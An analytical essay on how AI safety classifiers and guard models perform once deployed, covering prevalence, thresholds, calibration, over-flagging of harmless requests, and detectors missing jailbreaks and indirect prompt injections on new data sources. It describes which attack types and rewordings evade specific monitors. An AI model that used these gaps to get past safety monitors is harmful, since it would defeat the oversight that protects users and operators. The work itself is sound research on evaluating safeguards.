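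They also give a hypothetical example of a doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One study took infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and uninfected ones from an orthopaedic clinic, and found sensitivity and specificity of 97%. At the 10% prevalence in the doctor's practice, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 78%. Another study tested the general population, also at 10% prevalence, and found sensitivity of 72% and specificity of 92%, for a precision of 50%. A doctor who correctly adjusted the first study for prevalence would still badly overestimate the test's precision, because its sensitivity and specificity were also lower in the general population.

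Many safety benchmarks resemble the clinic study, with blatantly harmful prompts from one source and plainly harmless ones from another. If violations in deployment are closer to the boundary of what the policy allows, recall will probably be lower than on the benchmark. The analogy is imperfect because a jailbreak can disguise an extremely harmful request and make it hard to detect, and a glucose test has no obvious counterpart to that disguise.

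The false positive rate can rise or fall by a lot. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's classifiers for chemical-weapons content on harmless chemistry questions. The false positive rate was 1.50% on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and 26.05% on questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a false positive rate on model responses of 4.3% on a dataset used during development and 56.3% on one the developers held back, and concludes that the development figure does not transfer.

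Most messages to a support desk are about parcels and refunds, so the classifier's false positive rate there might well be lower than the developer's figure. If it is 1%, and recall is 75% because more of the violations are borderline, the classifier would make 750 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms a day. Its precision would be 7.0%, compared with 2.9% from the prevalence correction alone. If the developer reported results by input type, the company could use the transport formula to correct for the different mix, but only where performance within each type is stable.

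According to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, researchers report changes in specificity much more often than changes in sensitivity. I expect the same for safety classifiers, because harmless messages are easier to collect than harmful ones.

### Thresholds and confidence scores

A threshold that is right for a balanced benchmark is usually too low for live traffic. Suppose that at a higher threshold the developer's classifier catches 60% of harmful inputs and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Its F1 on the balanced test would be 0.750, compared with 0.933 at the original threshold, so a developer who maximises F1 would keep the original. In the support assistant, however, the higher threshold gives 600 correct flags and about 500 false alarms a day, for an F1 of 0.57. That is about ten times the original threshold's 0.056.

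F1 shouldn't decide which threshold to use, though. The higher threshold misses 300 more harmful messages a day but avoids about 29,500 false alarms, so it is the better choice unless a miss is more than about 98 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a credible threat of violence may be that bad, but missing a rude message probably isn't. In *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012) similarly use tuberculosis tests to argue that thresholds should depend on the setting.

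If a classifier's score is a reliable probability, the operator can calculate the threshold. Flagging is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above 1/(1 + λ), which is 50% if misses and false alarms are equally bad and about 1% if a miss is 100 times worse. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the inputs to which it gives a score of 0.9 are violations. But a score that is calibrated at one prevalence is not calibrated at another. Going from 50% to 0.1% divides the odds by 999:

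| Score, calibrated at 50% prevalence | Probability of a violation at 0.1% prevalence |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

If a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, the right threshold is about 0.01 on the balanced test and 0.91 in the support assistant. This conversion assumes that the scores were calibrated on the balanced test and that only the share of harmful inputs has changed.

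Guard models' confidence scores often don't match their accuracy. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. It measured expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The lowest average error was 14.4% for prompts, by WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, by MD-Judge. WildGuard's error ranged from 4.4% on one prompt dataset to 33.8% on another. Most of the models tended to be overconfident.

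A classifier can have a high F1 and still be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. Overconfidence can't account for most of that error. An F1 of 92.8% means that at least 86% of the verdicts were correct, so overconfidence could contribute at most about 13 points. The rest would have to come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

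Hu found that all six general-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* were overconfident, averaging 94% confidence but only 74% accuracy. The four dedicated guards were better calibrated on average and raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one constant. It reduced calibration error in Hu's general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu suggests that a deployer can get calibrated thresholds by fitting this constant on a validation set. I think this works only if harmful inputs are about as common in the validation set as in the deployment. Adjusting scores from a prevalence of 50% to one of 0.1% requires subtracting about 6.9 from their log-odds. Dividing by a constant can't make that shift, since it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

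Hu also suggests sending the lowest-confidence verdicts to human reviewers. When people reviewed half of the items, the average error rate on the remainder fell from 26% to 15%. For the support assistant, half would be 500,000 messages a day.

Developers can set a threshold that doesn't depend on how common harmful inputs are by fixing the false positive rate on a set of harmless data, but the rate can be much higher on other harmless data. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), thresholds that flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts flagged between 30% and 40%, depending on the monitor, of harmless prompts that researchers had reworded to resemble disguised attacks. The protected model refused only 4.5% of the reworded prompts.

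Doctors have had the same difficulty with questionnaires. *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires* applied two pairs of cut-offs for somatic symptom disorder to unselected primary care patients. Both pairs came from studies where the disorder was common. One pair classified 9% of the patients as positive and the other 23%.

### Flag rates on live traffic

A few developers publish how often their classifiers intervene in real use. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which look for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) evaluated their final system in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which it scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything.

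| System | Published rate |
| --- | --- |
| Early prototype (Sharma and colleagues) | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Later version, chemical weapons only (Sharma and colleagues) | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations |
| Last-generation system (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.073% of production queries refused |
| Exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.038% |
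| Two-stage cascade (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.036% |
| Final system (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. The earlier number is an increase in refusals on a sample of conversations, amounting to 19 of them, and it comes from a classifier with a narrower policy. Against the last-generation system in their own table, the reduction is about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refuse less than the final one. (The final system is much cheaper to run and did better against human attackers, so it may still be the best choice.)

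The table also shows how well a threshold carries over to production. The researchers set the last-generation and exchange classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the classifiers refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. These differences are far smaller than the jump from 1% to over 30% on reworded prompts, presumably because WildChat is a much better match for ordinary Claude traffic.

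A flag rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F

If a classifier flags 0.05% of queries and violations are rare, its false positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 0.05%, or 500 in a million. The flag rate alone is almost no help in estimating recall, since a classifier that misses every violation can also have a low flag rate. It doesn't determine precision either, because those 500 flags could include 400 real violations or none.

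A company also can't reliably estimate prevalence from its flag rate. In the support assistant, the flag rate is 3.087%, and a company that knew recall was exactly 90% and the false positive rate exactly 3% could calculate a prevalence of 0.1%. But if the true false positive rate were 2.9%, the flag rate would be 2.987%, and a company that still assumed 3% would calculate a prevalence below zero.

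Developers may also flag harmless requests on purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects to a weaker model, in under 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the cybersecurity classifiers to catch requests it knew were probably benign, as a safety margin. The 5% figure therefore doesn't show how many sessions were harmful.

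Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, cutting biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. That drop reflects changes to the classifier rather than to how dangerous its users were. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

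An average over all traffic can badly mislead a company with specialised users. At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, as Anthropic acknowledged, so a biology company that planned around "under 5%" would have greatly underestimated how many of its requests would be diverted. The rate on a benchmark can also differ from the average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives pass rates on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, of 22.8% for the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% for those that its safeguards diverted and 22.0% overall, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

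The flag rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per session. If a session contains 20 messages and flags are independent, flagging 0.26% of messages affects 5% of sessions. Under the same assumption, the developer's 3% false positive rate would wrongly flag at least one message in 26% of ten-message support conversations. False alarms probably cluster in the same conversations, so fewer customers would be affected, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly.

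## Does accuracy on familiar datasets predict accuracy on new sources of input?

The selection diagram for the support assistant had no S pointing at the message, which means harmful messages of a given type were assumed to be alike in the test and in deployment. That assumption can fail when the messages come from a new source, and the usual split into training and test sets doesn't check it.

### Random splits and dataset shortcuts

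In five-fold cross-validation, a developer pools several datasets, shuffles the items and splits the pool into five parts. They train a classifier on four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. The classifier is tested on new items, but only from datasets that also supplied training examples.

Datasets have quirks unrelated to harm, and researchers call a classification rule that relies on one a shortcut. Suppose all the harmful items in a pool are role-play jailbreaks and all the harmless ones are office emails. A classifier that only checks for a "Subject:" line would score 100% on a random split of that pool, but it would let through every harmful email.

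*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much random splits overstate accuracy. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The study pools 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI system. An injection is indirect if the attacker plants it in an email or other text that the system reads. Fomin merged two of the datasets, leaving 17, of which six are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless.

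The main classifier was a probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC was 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation. Fomin then trained the probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC over all these predictions was 0.912, which means the probe put 8.8% of malicious–harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%.

AUC also fell for three other base models, from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B and from 0.998 to 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin picked each model's layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, which would, if anything, raise the lower figures. But the pooled AUC compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, so some of the drop could come from differences in their scales. AUC within a single dataset avoids this problem. It ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the six datasets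 that contain both malicious and harmless prompts.

Six datasets come with an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new items from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the probe had seen none of that dataset:

| Dataset | Familiar dataset | Left-out dataset | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
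| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so the gaps are approximate.

The transport formula requires recall to be stable within each input type, and these results are more evidence that it often isn't. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mostly of direct harmful requests, but when Fomin left each out in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. A dataset that is easy for one base model can also be hard for another. Recall on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool call results, was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

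### Why the gap is hard to close

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the probe's activations, and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many more components, most of them inactive. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, a safety classifier can label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset.

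That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears in datasets that contain both classes, averaging 12.5 points across five of them. (Fomin left out BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, tables and code, because 95% of it is malicious.) Recognizing one of these datasets isn't enough to determine a prompt's label, so the probe had probably also learned cues that separate malicious from harmless prompts in one dataset but not in another.

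Fomin tried seven fixes:

| Fix | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Training against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving items from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Weighting attack categories equally | −0.8 |
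| Balancing malicious and harmless items | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Deleting shortcut features (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The tuning wasn't exhaustive, but no method came close to closing the gap. The most informative failure was deleting directions, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that some of the information that identifies the dataset also helps to identify attacks, so removing it makes detection worse. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcut features cause the gap, since deleting the 14 found in Llama-3.1-8B barely changed the AUC.

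### Deployed guard models and judge prompts

Fomin compared the probe, always on left-out datasets, with two guard models from Meta. Llama Guard 3 looks for harmful content, and Prompt Guard 2 looks for jailbreaks and injections. This table gives detection rates with the probe's threshold set to match each guard's false positive rate:

| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, same 0.4% false positive rate | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, same 3.0% false positive rate |
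| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

According to the paper, the probe catches more indirect injections than either guard at matched false positive rates. Its figures support this for Llama Guard, but Prompt Guard caught nearly twice as many as the probe. Some of Llama Guard's low scores may reflect its policy, since asking a chatbot for a password isn't obviously harmful content. The comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the guards lose on new sources, because there are no matching figures for them on familiar ones.

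Fomin also prompted Llama-3.1-8B itself to act as the classifier, or judge, and tried four different prompts on 10,054 indirect injections and harmless texts:

| Judge prompt | Injections detected | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Gives the model the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

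The analyst prompt flagged 91.1% of the harmless BIPIA emails, which makes it unusable on email. But strictness doesn't fully explain the differences between prompts, because mentioning indirect injection improved both columns. An earlier abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* concludes that the two guards and the judge all fail on indirect attacks, detecting 7% to 37% of them. For the judge, that conclusion holds with the plain prompt but is much weaker with the prompt that includes examples.

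Fomin acknowledges that the method's main limit is its use of datasets as stand-ins for deployments. If the datasets were built in similar ways, leaving one out will understate the loss in deployment. If they differ from live traffic, the estimated loss could be too high or too low. The method also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the classifier. The 8 to 16 points apply to probes that Fomin trained, so a deployer can't simply subtract them from another developer's AUC.

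### From Reddit to chat logs

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, had data from a deployment. At IBM, they trained a self-harm detector on 40,000 Reddit posts. Posts from the forum SuicideWatch counted as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers counted as harmless, so each post's label depended only on its forum. On posts held out from training, the detector had a recall of 96.0%, a false positive rate of 1.8% and an F1 of 97.1%.

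They then ran it on 20,000 entries from internal logs of conversations with language models, keeping only entries on which five annotators agreed. Recall fell to 36.0%, but accuracy rose from 97.2% to 99.4% because almost everything in the logs was harmless.

F1 is misleading here too. The paper reports an F1 of 16.4% for the logs, but its precision of 30.2% and recall of 36.0% imply 32.8%. The published rates also imply that about 89 of the 20,000 entries concerned self-harm. At that prevalence, a detector that kept its Reddit recall and false positive rate would have an F1 of about 32% and miss 4% of the self-harm entries. The detector actually missed 64%. Correcting only for prevalence happens to give a close estimate of F1 because the false positive rate also fell, to 0.4%, which offset the drop in recall.

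Zhang and Ren suspected that machine-written text was part of the problem, so they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall dropped from 96.0% to 69.9%. They report that more than 98% of the paraphrases were close in meaning to the originals by an automatic measure. One of their two printed examples passes that check even though it leaves out more than half of the post, so missing content may explain some of the drop in recall.

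Zhang and Ren greatly improved the detector's results on the logs by retraining it with harmless entries it had wrongly flagged. Recall rose to 93.3% and F1 to 87.4%. But the test entries came from the same source as the added training entries, and Zhang and Ren don't say whether they kept the training entries out of the test. The retrained detectors still had low precision, recall and F1 on two public moderation datasets, which Zhang and Ren attribute partly to labelling errors in those datasets.

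### New domains and languages

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and code generation. The benchmark, also named GuardSet-X, takes its rules from more than 150 policy documents. The researchers had language models with little safety training write violations of each rule, then used further prompting to produce harmless counterparts on the same topics.

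Few models did well in every domain. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 81.6% on cybersecurity and 13.8% on code generation, and WildGuard had 86.5% on finance and 55.0% on code generation. Since about half of the items are violations, a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67%. None of the 19 models reached that level on code generation. The main weakness was usually low recall. On social media, for example, average precision was 70% and average recall was 48%.

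*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that guard models built for general conversation are weak in specialised fields full of jargon. The POLY-GUARD results only partly support this claim, because both IBM Granite Guardian models scored higher on finance than on social media.

Each new domain in POLY-GUARD also brings a new policy, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused a low score. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 5.3% on items based on the EU AI Act, probably in large part because its fixed categories don't cover much of what the Act restricts. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

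Language is easier to isolate, because researchers can translate the same kind of content and keep the rule. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, started from questions written by experts in six African countries. Language models turned these into policies and conversations, and Google Translate put both into ten African languages. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Classifier | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and policy translated |
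| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7% | 30.3% | 41.8% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |

The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard are about 2 points apart in English but 26 points apart when everything is translated, so the English scores don't predict the difference. PolyGuard, a multilingual classifier unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark, is the only one of the four whose score stays about the same. However, flagging every conversation would probably score higher, since the researchers generated one violating conversation for each compliant one. Some of the losses may be due to poor translation, as native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages.

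*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) has more encouraging results for chat models. It repeats an older test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026 and finds that the safety gap between widely used and less widely used languages has largely closed for frontier models. But the test evaluates the models' own responses, and the smaller models that companies run as classifiers may not have improved as much.

### Test items in the training data

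A benchmark score can also be too high because the classifier was trained on the benchmark. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of this by comparing accuracy on public prompts with accuracy on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young suggests it may be the better choice against new attacks.

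The comparison is weak evidence of contamination. About 93% of the new prompts are meant to be refused, while the public ones include many harmless prompts, so a classifier that seldom flags anything would lose accuracy even if it had memorised nothing. The new prompts are also much subtler. One printed example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow. Young concedes that the study can't prove contamination. A small gap also doesn't show that a classifier is good, since flagging prompts by coin toss would produce no gap.

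*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) offers better evidence, from a search of the training data of prompt-injection detectors. One detector, PIGuard, had trained on 1,116 complete inputs from the BIPIA benchmark. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, the most of the 15 detectors tested, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents.

PIGuard seems to have learned what BIPIA inputs look like more than the wording of particular attacks. It had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the ones it hadn't. The comparison is rough because only nine attacks were new, but there is no sign that training on an attack helped PIGuard catch it. A developer who removes copied attack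 strings from the training data could therefore still get an inflated score if the training and test inputs share a format.

A random split can also put one version of a prompt in the training data and a near-copy in the test data. *Gate AI* (2026) describes running cross-validation twice, once with a random split and once with near-duplicates kept on the same side of each split. The difference between the two scores estimates how much near-duplicates raise the score. Fomin also found exact duplicates, which made up 10.5% of the data in one audit. All were harmless prompts shared between harmless datasets. Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove its duplicates from the others, so removing them would probably widen the gap in accuracy between familiar and left-out datasets.

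### When accuracy carries over

Some classifiers keep their accuracy on new inputs. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector of attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers trained it on three of four families of attack at a time, and it caught 99.98% of the remaining family on average, with no false positives. But all four families have the same goal, and the harmless prompts in training and testing came from one pool, so a detector that had only learned to recognise that pool could do just as well.

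*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a more convincing case because the whole test came from elsewhere. The smallest version of this multilingual classifier scored 86.1 both on its developers' own test and on an outside benchmark built from different English prompts. But both tests consist of translated English safety data, and the developers tracked the outside benchmark throughout development, so it wasn't entirely new.

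Liu looked for overlap between the training data of a Horizon-Labs detector and each of the benchmarks, and found none. The detector had trained on inputs in the style of agent data. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, which simulates customer-service agents, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA's emails, tables and code.

In the successful cases, the new inputs resembled the training inputs in form, even when the attacks were new. POLY-GUARD's results fit this pattern. The smaller Granite Guardian's F1 varied by less than 2 points between messaging, community and streaming platforms, and by more than 25 points between finance and code. This pattern is similar to the overlap condition, applied to the classifier's training data. However, resemblance is easier to see afterwards than to predict. The share of inputs that Fomin's probe caught differed by more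 than a factor of two between AdvBench and HarmBench, which most people would say look alike.

Detector rankings carry over between datasets somewhat better for false positives than for detection. Liu compared detector rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.67 for false positive rates and 0.28 for detection. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, it was 0.01 for detection. False positive rates themselves can still change a lot. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench.

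A deployer can correct the false positive rate by resetting the threshold using its own harmless messages. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. One jailbreak detector then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chat model it was monitoring. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false positives closer to the target, but recall was then low for some families of attack, even where AUC was high. A deployer can't detect that problem with harmless messages alone, so it also needs harmful examples from the new source.

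## What happens when one prompt carries several policies?

Google trained and evaluated ShieldGemma with one policy per call, and users who put several policies in one prompt report a sharp drop in accuracy. The company with the support assistant could have the same problem, because it has eight policies to enforce and the developer tested its classifier with one.

### The ShieldGemma threads

The reports come from two public threads on Hugging Face, which hosts ShieldGemma's weights. In *Check for all the policies at once*, the user gaussfer wrote that the model did a fantastic job on a single policy, but adding all the policies to the prompt didn't work. Google replied that the longer context can significantly degrade performance and advised checking the policies one at a time.

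In *Checking multiple policy rules*, AmenRa asked whether the model could check several rules in one pass. The developers replied that they had trained and evaluated it on one policy per call and recommended using it that way. A follow-up poster reported that it did very well with one policy but very poorly with several, and asked for a better prompt. The developers had none to suggest and said they didn't expect the model to perform well with several policies. A user whose team had noticed a "dramatic drop" then asked Google to add a warning to the model card, since neither the card nor the paper mentioned the limitation.

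Google's later reply conflicts with its earlier ones. Google repeated that the training and evaluation used one policy per call, but added that ShieldGemma is "likely capable of handling multiple policy rules simultaneously". It cited no test, only how such systems generally work, so the earlier advice deserves more weight. The user who had asked for the warning disagreed, but had changed jobs and no longer had the numbers.

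The users in both threads agree that accuracy fell, but none of them gives figures, so a "dramatic" drop could be 10 points or 50. They also don't say how many policies they used or what data they tested on.

As of January 2026, the model card on Google's developer site had no such warning. It says the input includes "a set of policies", which a reader could easily take to mean that one prompt can carry several. The example prompt contains one policy and asks whether the text violates "the above principle". An older copy on Hugging Face, Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, has the same wording. Both copies do warn that the model is highly sensitive to how the user describes the safety principles.

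The output format is also poorly suited to a prompt with several policies. ShieldGemma's answer starts with "Yes" or "No", and its score is the probability of "Yes". With eight policies in the prompt, the company couldn't tell from a "Yes" which policy the message violates.

### Scores for gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI allows several policies in one prompt. Its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, a maker of open-source safety tools, says that additional policies lead to "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" but doesn't quantify them. The guide recommends trying the model with policies added and removed.

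According to the guide, the model can give reasonable output with a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens is best. For a long policy with several categories, OpenAI suggests compressing each part to 300 to 600 tokens, including definitions and examples. Eight policies of that size would total 2,400 to 4,800 tokens, at least four times the recommended length for the whole prompt.

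In OpenAI's technical report, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b has much the same gap between its scores as the smaller version. Its exact-match accuracy is 46.3% on the internal test with several policies, but its F1 is 82.9% on the 2022 moderation dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat. Much of the gap may come from the scoring, so these results don't show that adding policies nearly halves the model's accuracy.

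When a classifier applies eight policies, a stricter scoring rule can lower its score even if every verdict stays the same. False alarms also accumulate, because each policy is another chance to flag a harmless message. Both effects occur even if each policy has its own call. Interference is a separate problem that occurs when other policies in the prompt change the verdict on one policy.

### Strict scoring

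Suppose a classifier is right 93% of the time on each of eight policies, and its errors are independent. The probability that all eight verdicts are right is

0.93⁸ ≈ 56%.

The classifier is as accurate as before on each policy, but its exact-match accuracy has fallen by 37 points. If errors on different policies aren't independent, exact-match accuracy could be anywhere from 44% to 93%. It would be 44% if no two errors fell on the same message, and 93% if all the errors fell on the same messages.

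The score for a single set of outputs can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 records of agent behaviour, each with a list of rules, and asked which rules the agent had broken. GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether any rule had been broken 76.1% of the time, but named exactly the right set of rules only 52.7% of the time. On DynaBench, an older test in which each violating example appears to break only one rule, the two scores were 83.1% and 82.9%.

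OpenAI doesn't say how many policies were in its prompts, and the 46.3% means very different things depending on the number. If errors are independent and each policy is equally hard, the accuracy on each policy would have to be:

| Policies in the prompt | Accuracy on each policy |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 68.0% |
| 4 | 82.5% |
| 8 | 90.8% |
| 16 | 95.3% |

Strict scoring alone could explain the low score if the prompt carried 16 policies. With only two, the classifier would have to be wrong about each policy nearly a third of the time to score that low, and interference between the policies would be a plausible reason.

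OpenAI's published figures can't separate the effect of strict scoring from that of interference. The two F1 scores come from other texts and other policies, and F1 ignores correct verdicts of "no violation", which are probably most of the verdicts when a prompt contains many policies.

Strict scoring also magnifies differences between models. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b beats gpt-oss-120b, the general model it was fine-tuned from, by about 14 points on the internal test but by less than 3 on each public dataset. If the internal test used eight policies and errors on each were independent, a difference of about 4 points per policy would be enough to produce the 14-point gap.

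### Accumulated false alarms

If a company runs eight separate checks, each with a 3% false positive rate, and flags a message when any of them does, the share of harmless messages it flags is

1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22%,

again assuming independence. The true figure must lie between 3%, if all eight checks flag the same harmless messages, and 24%, if they never overlap. Overlap seems likely in practice, since an angry but harmless complaint could easily set off checks for both harassment and threats.

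For the support assistant, a combined false positive rate of 22% results in about 216,000 false alarms a day, up from about 30,000 with one policy. To keep the combined rate at 3%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.38%.

Combined recall rises slightly because the other checks sometimes mistakenly flag a violation that the matching check missed. Suppose a message violates one policy, and the matching check catches such messages 90% of the time. With mistaken flags from the seven other checks included, the company flags about 92% of them. Exact-match scoring would count the extra two points as errors because those violations were caught under the wrong policy.

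False positives still accumulate across policies when each policy is checked in a separate call, as Google recommends for ShieldGemma. A developer's false positive rate for one policy is therefore not an estimate of the rate for a product that enforces eight. If the developer publishes the result of every check on every test item, anyone can count the harmless items that set off at least one check, without assuming that the checks are independent.

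### Evidence of interference

To detect interference, researchers have to compare verdicts on the same policy and content with and without other policies in the prompt. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) come close to this for safety classifiers in *SafePyramid*. They wrote policies for 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. The simplest version of each policy has about 16 independent rules, of which the conversation breaks five or six. They gave the classifier the whole policy in one prompt, then asked about each rule in a separate call and combined the verdicts. Both methods use the same exact-match scoring, so stricter scoring can't explain the difference in results.

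| Model | All rules in one prompt | One rule per call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 47.8% |

Checking each rule in a separate call raised the larger safeguard model's score by 8 points and barely changed the smaller one's. GPT-5.5 scored 6 points higher with all the rules in one prompt, perhaps because comparing similar rules helped it determine which one applied.

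The effect on individual verdicts is smaller than it looks in the table. The paper's measure of rule-level disagreement implies that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got about 1.1 of the 16 rules wrong with all of them in one prompt and about 0.8 wrong in separate calls. Its accuracy per rule was therefore roughly 93% and 95%, a difference in line with OpenAI's description of the effect as "small but meaningful".

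The comparison is imperfect because the output format also changes. The model has to list the violated rules when given the single prompt, but answer yes or no in the separate calls. Zhang and colleagues also exclude refusals from the scores. Across all their policies, GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases with the full policy and 2.1% with separate calls.

On policies whose rules have exceptions and conditions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's exact match rose from 2.0% in one prompt to 42.3% in separate calls. Most of that gain probably came from giving the model the relevant parts of the policy already organised in each separate call, rather than from reducing interference, because finding those parts is a large part of the task.

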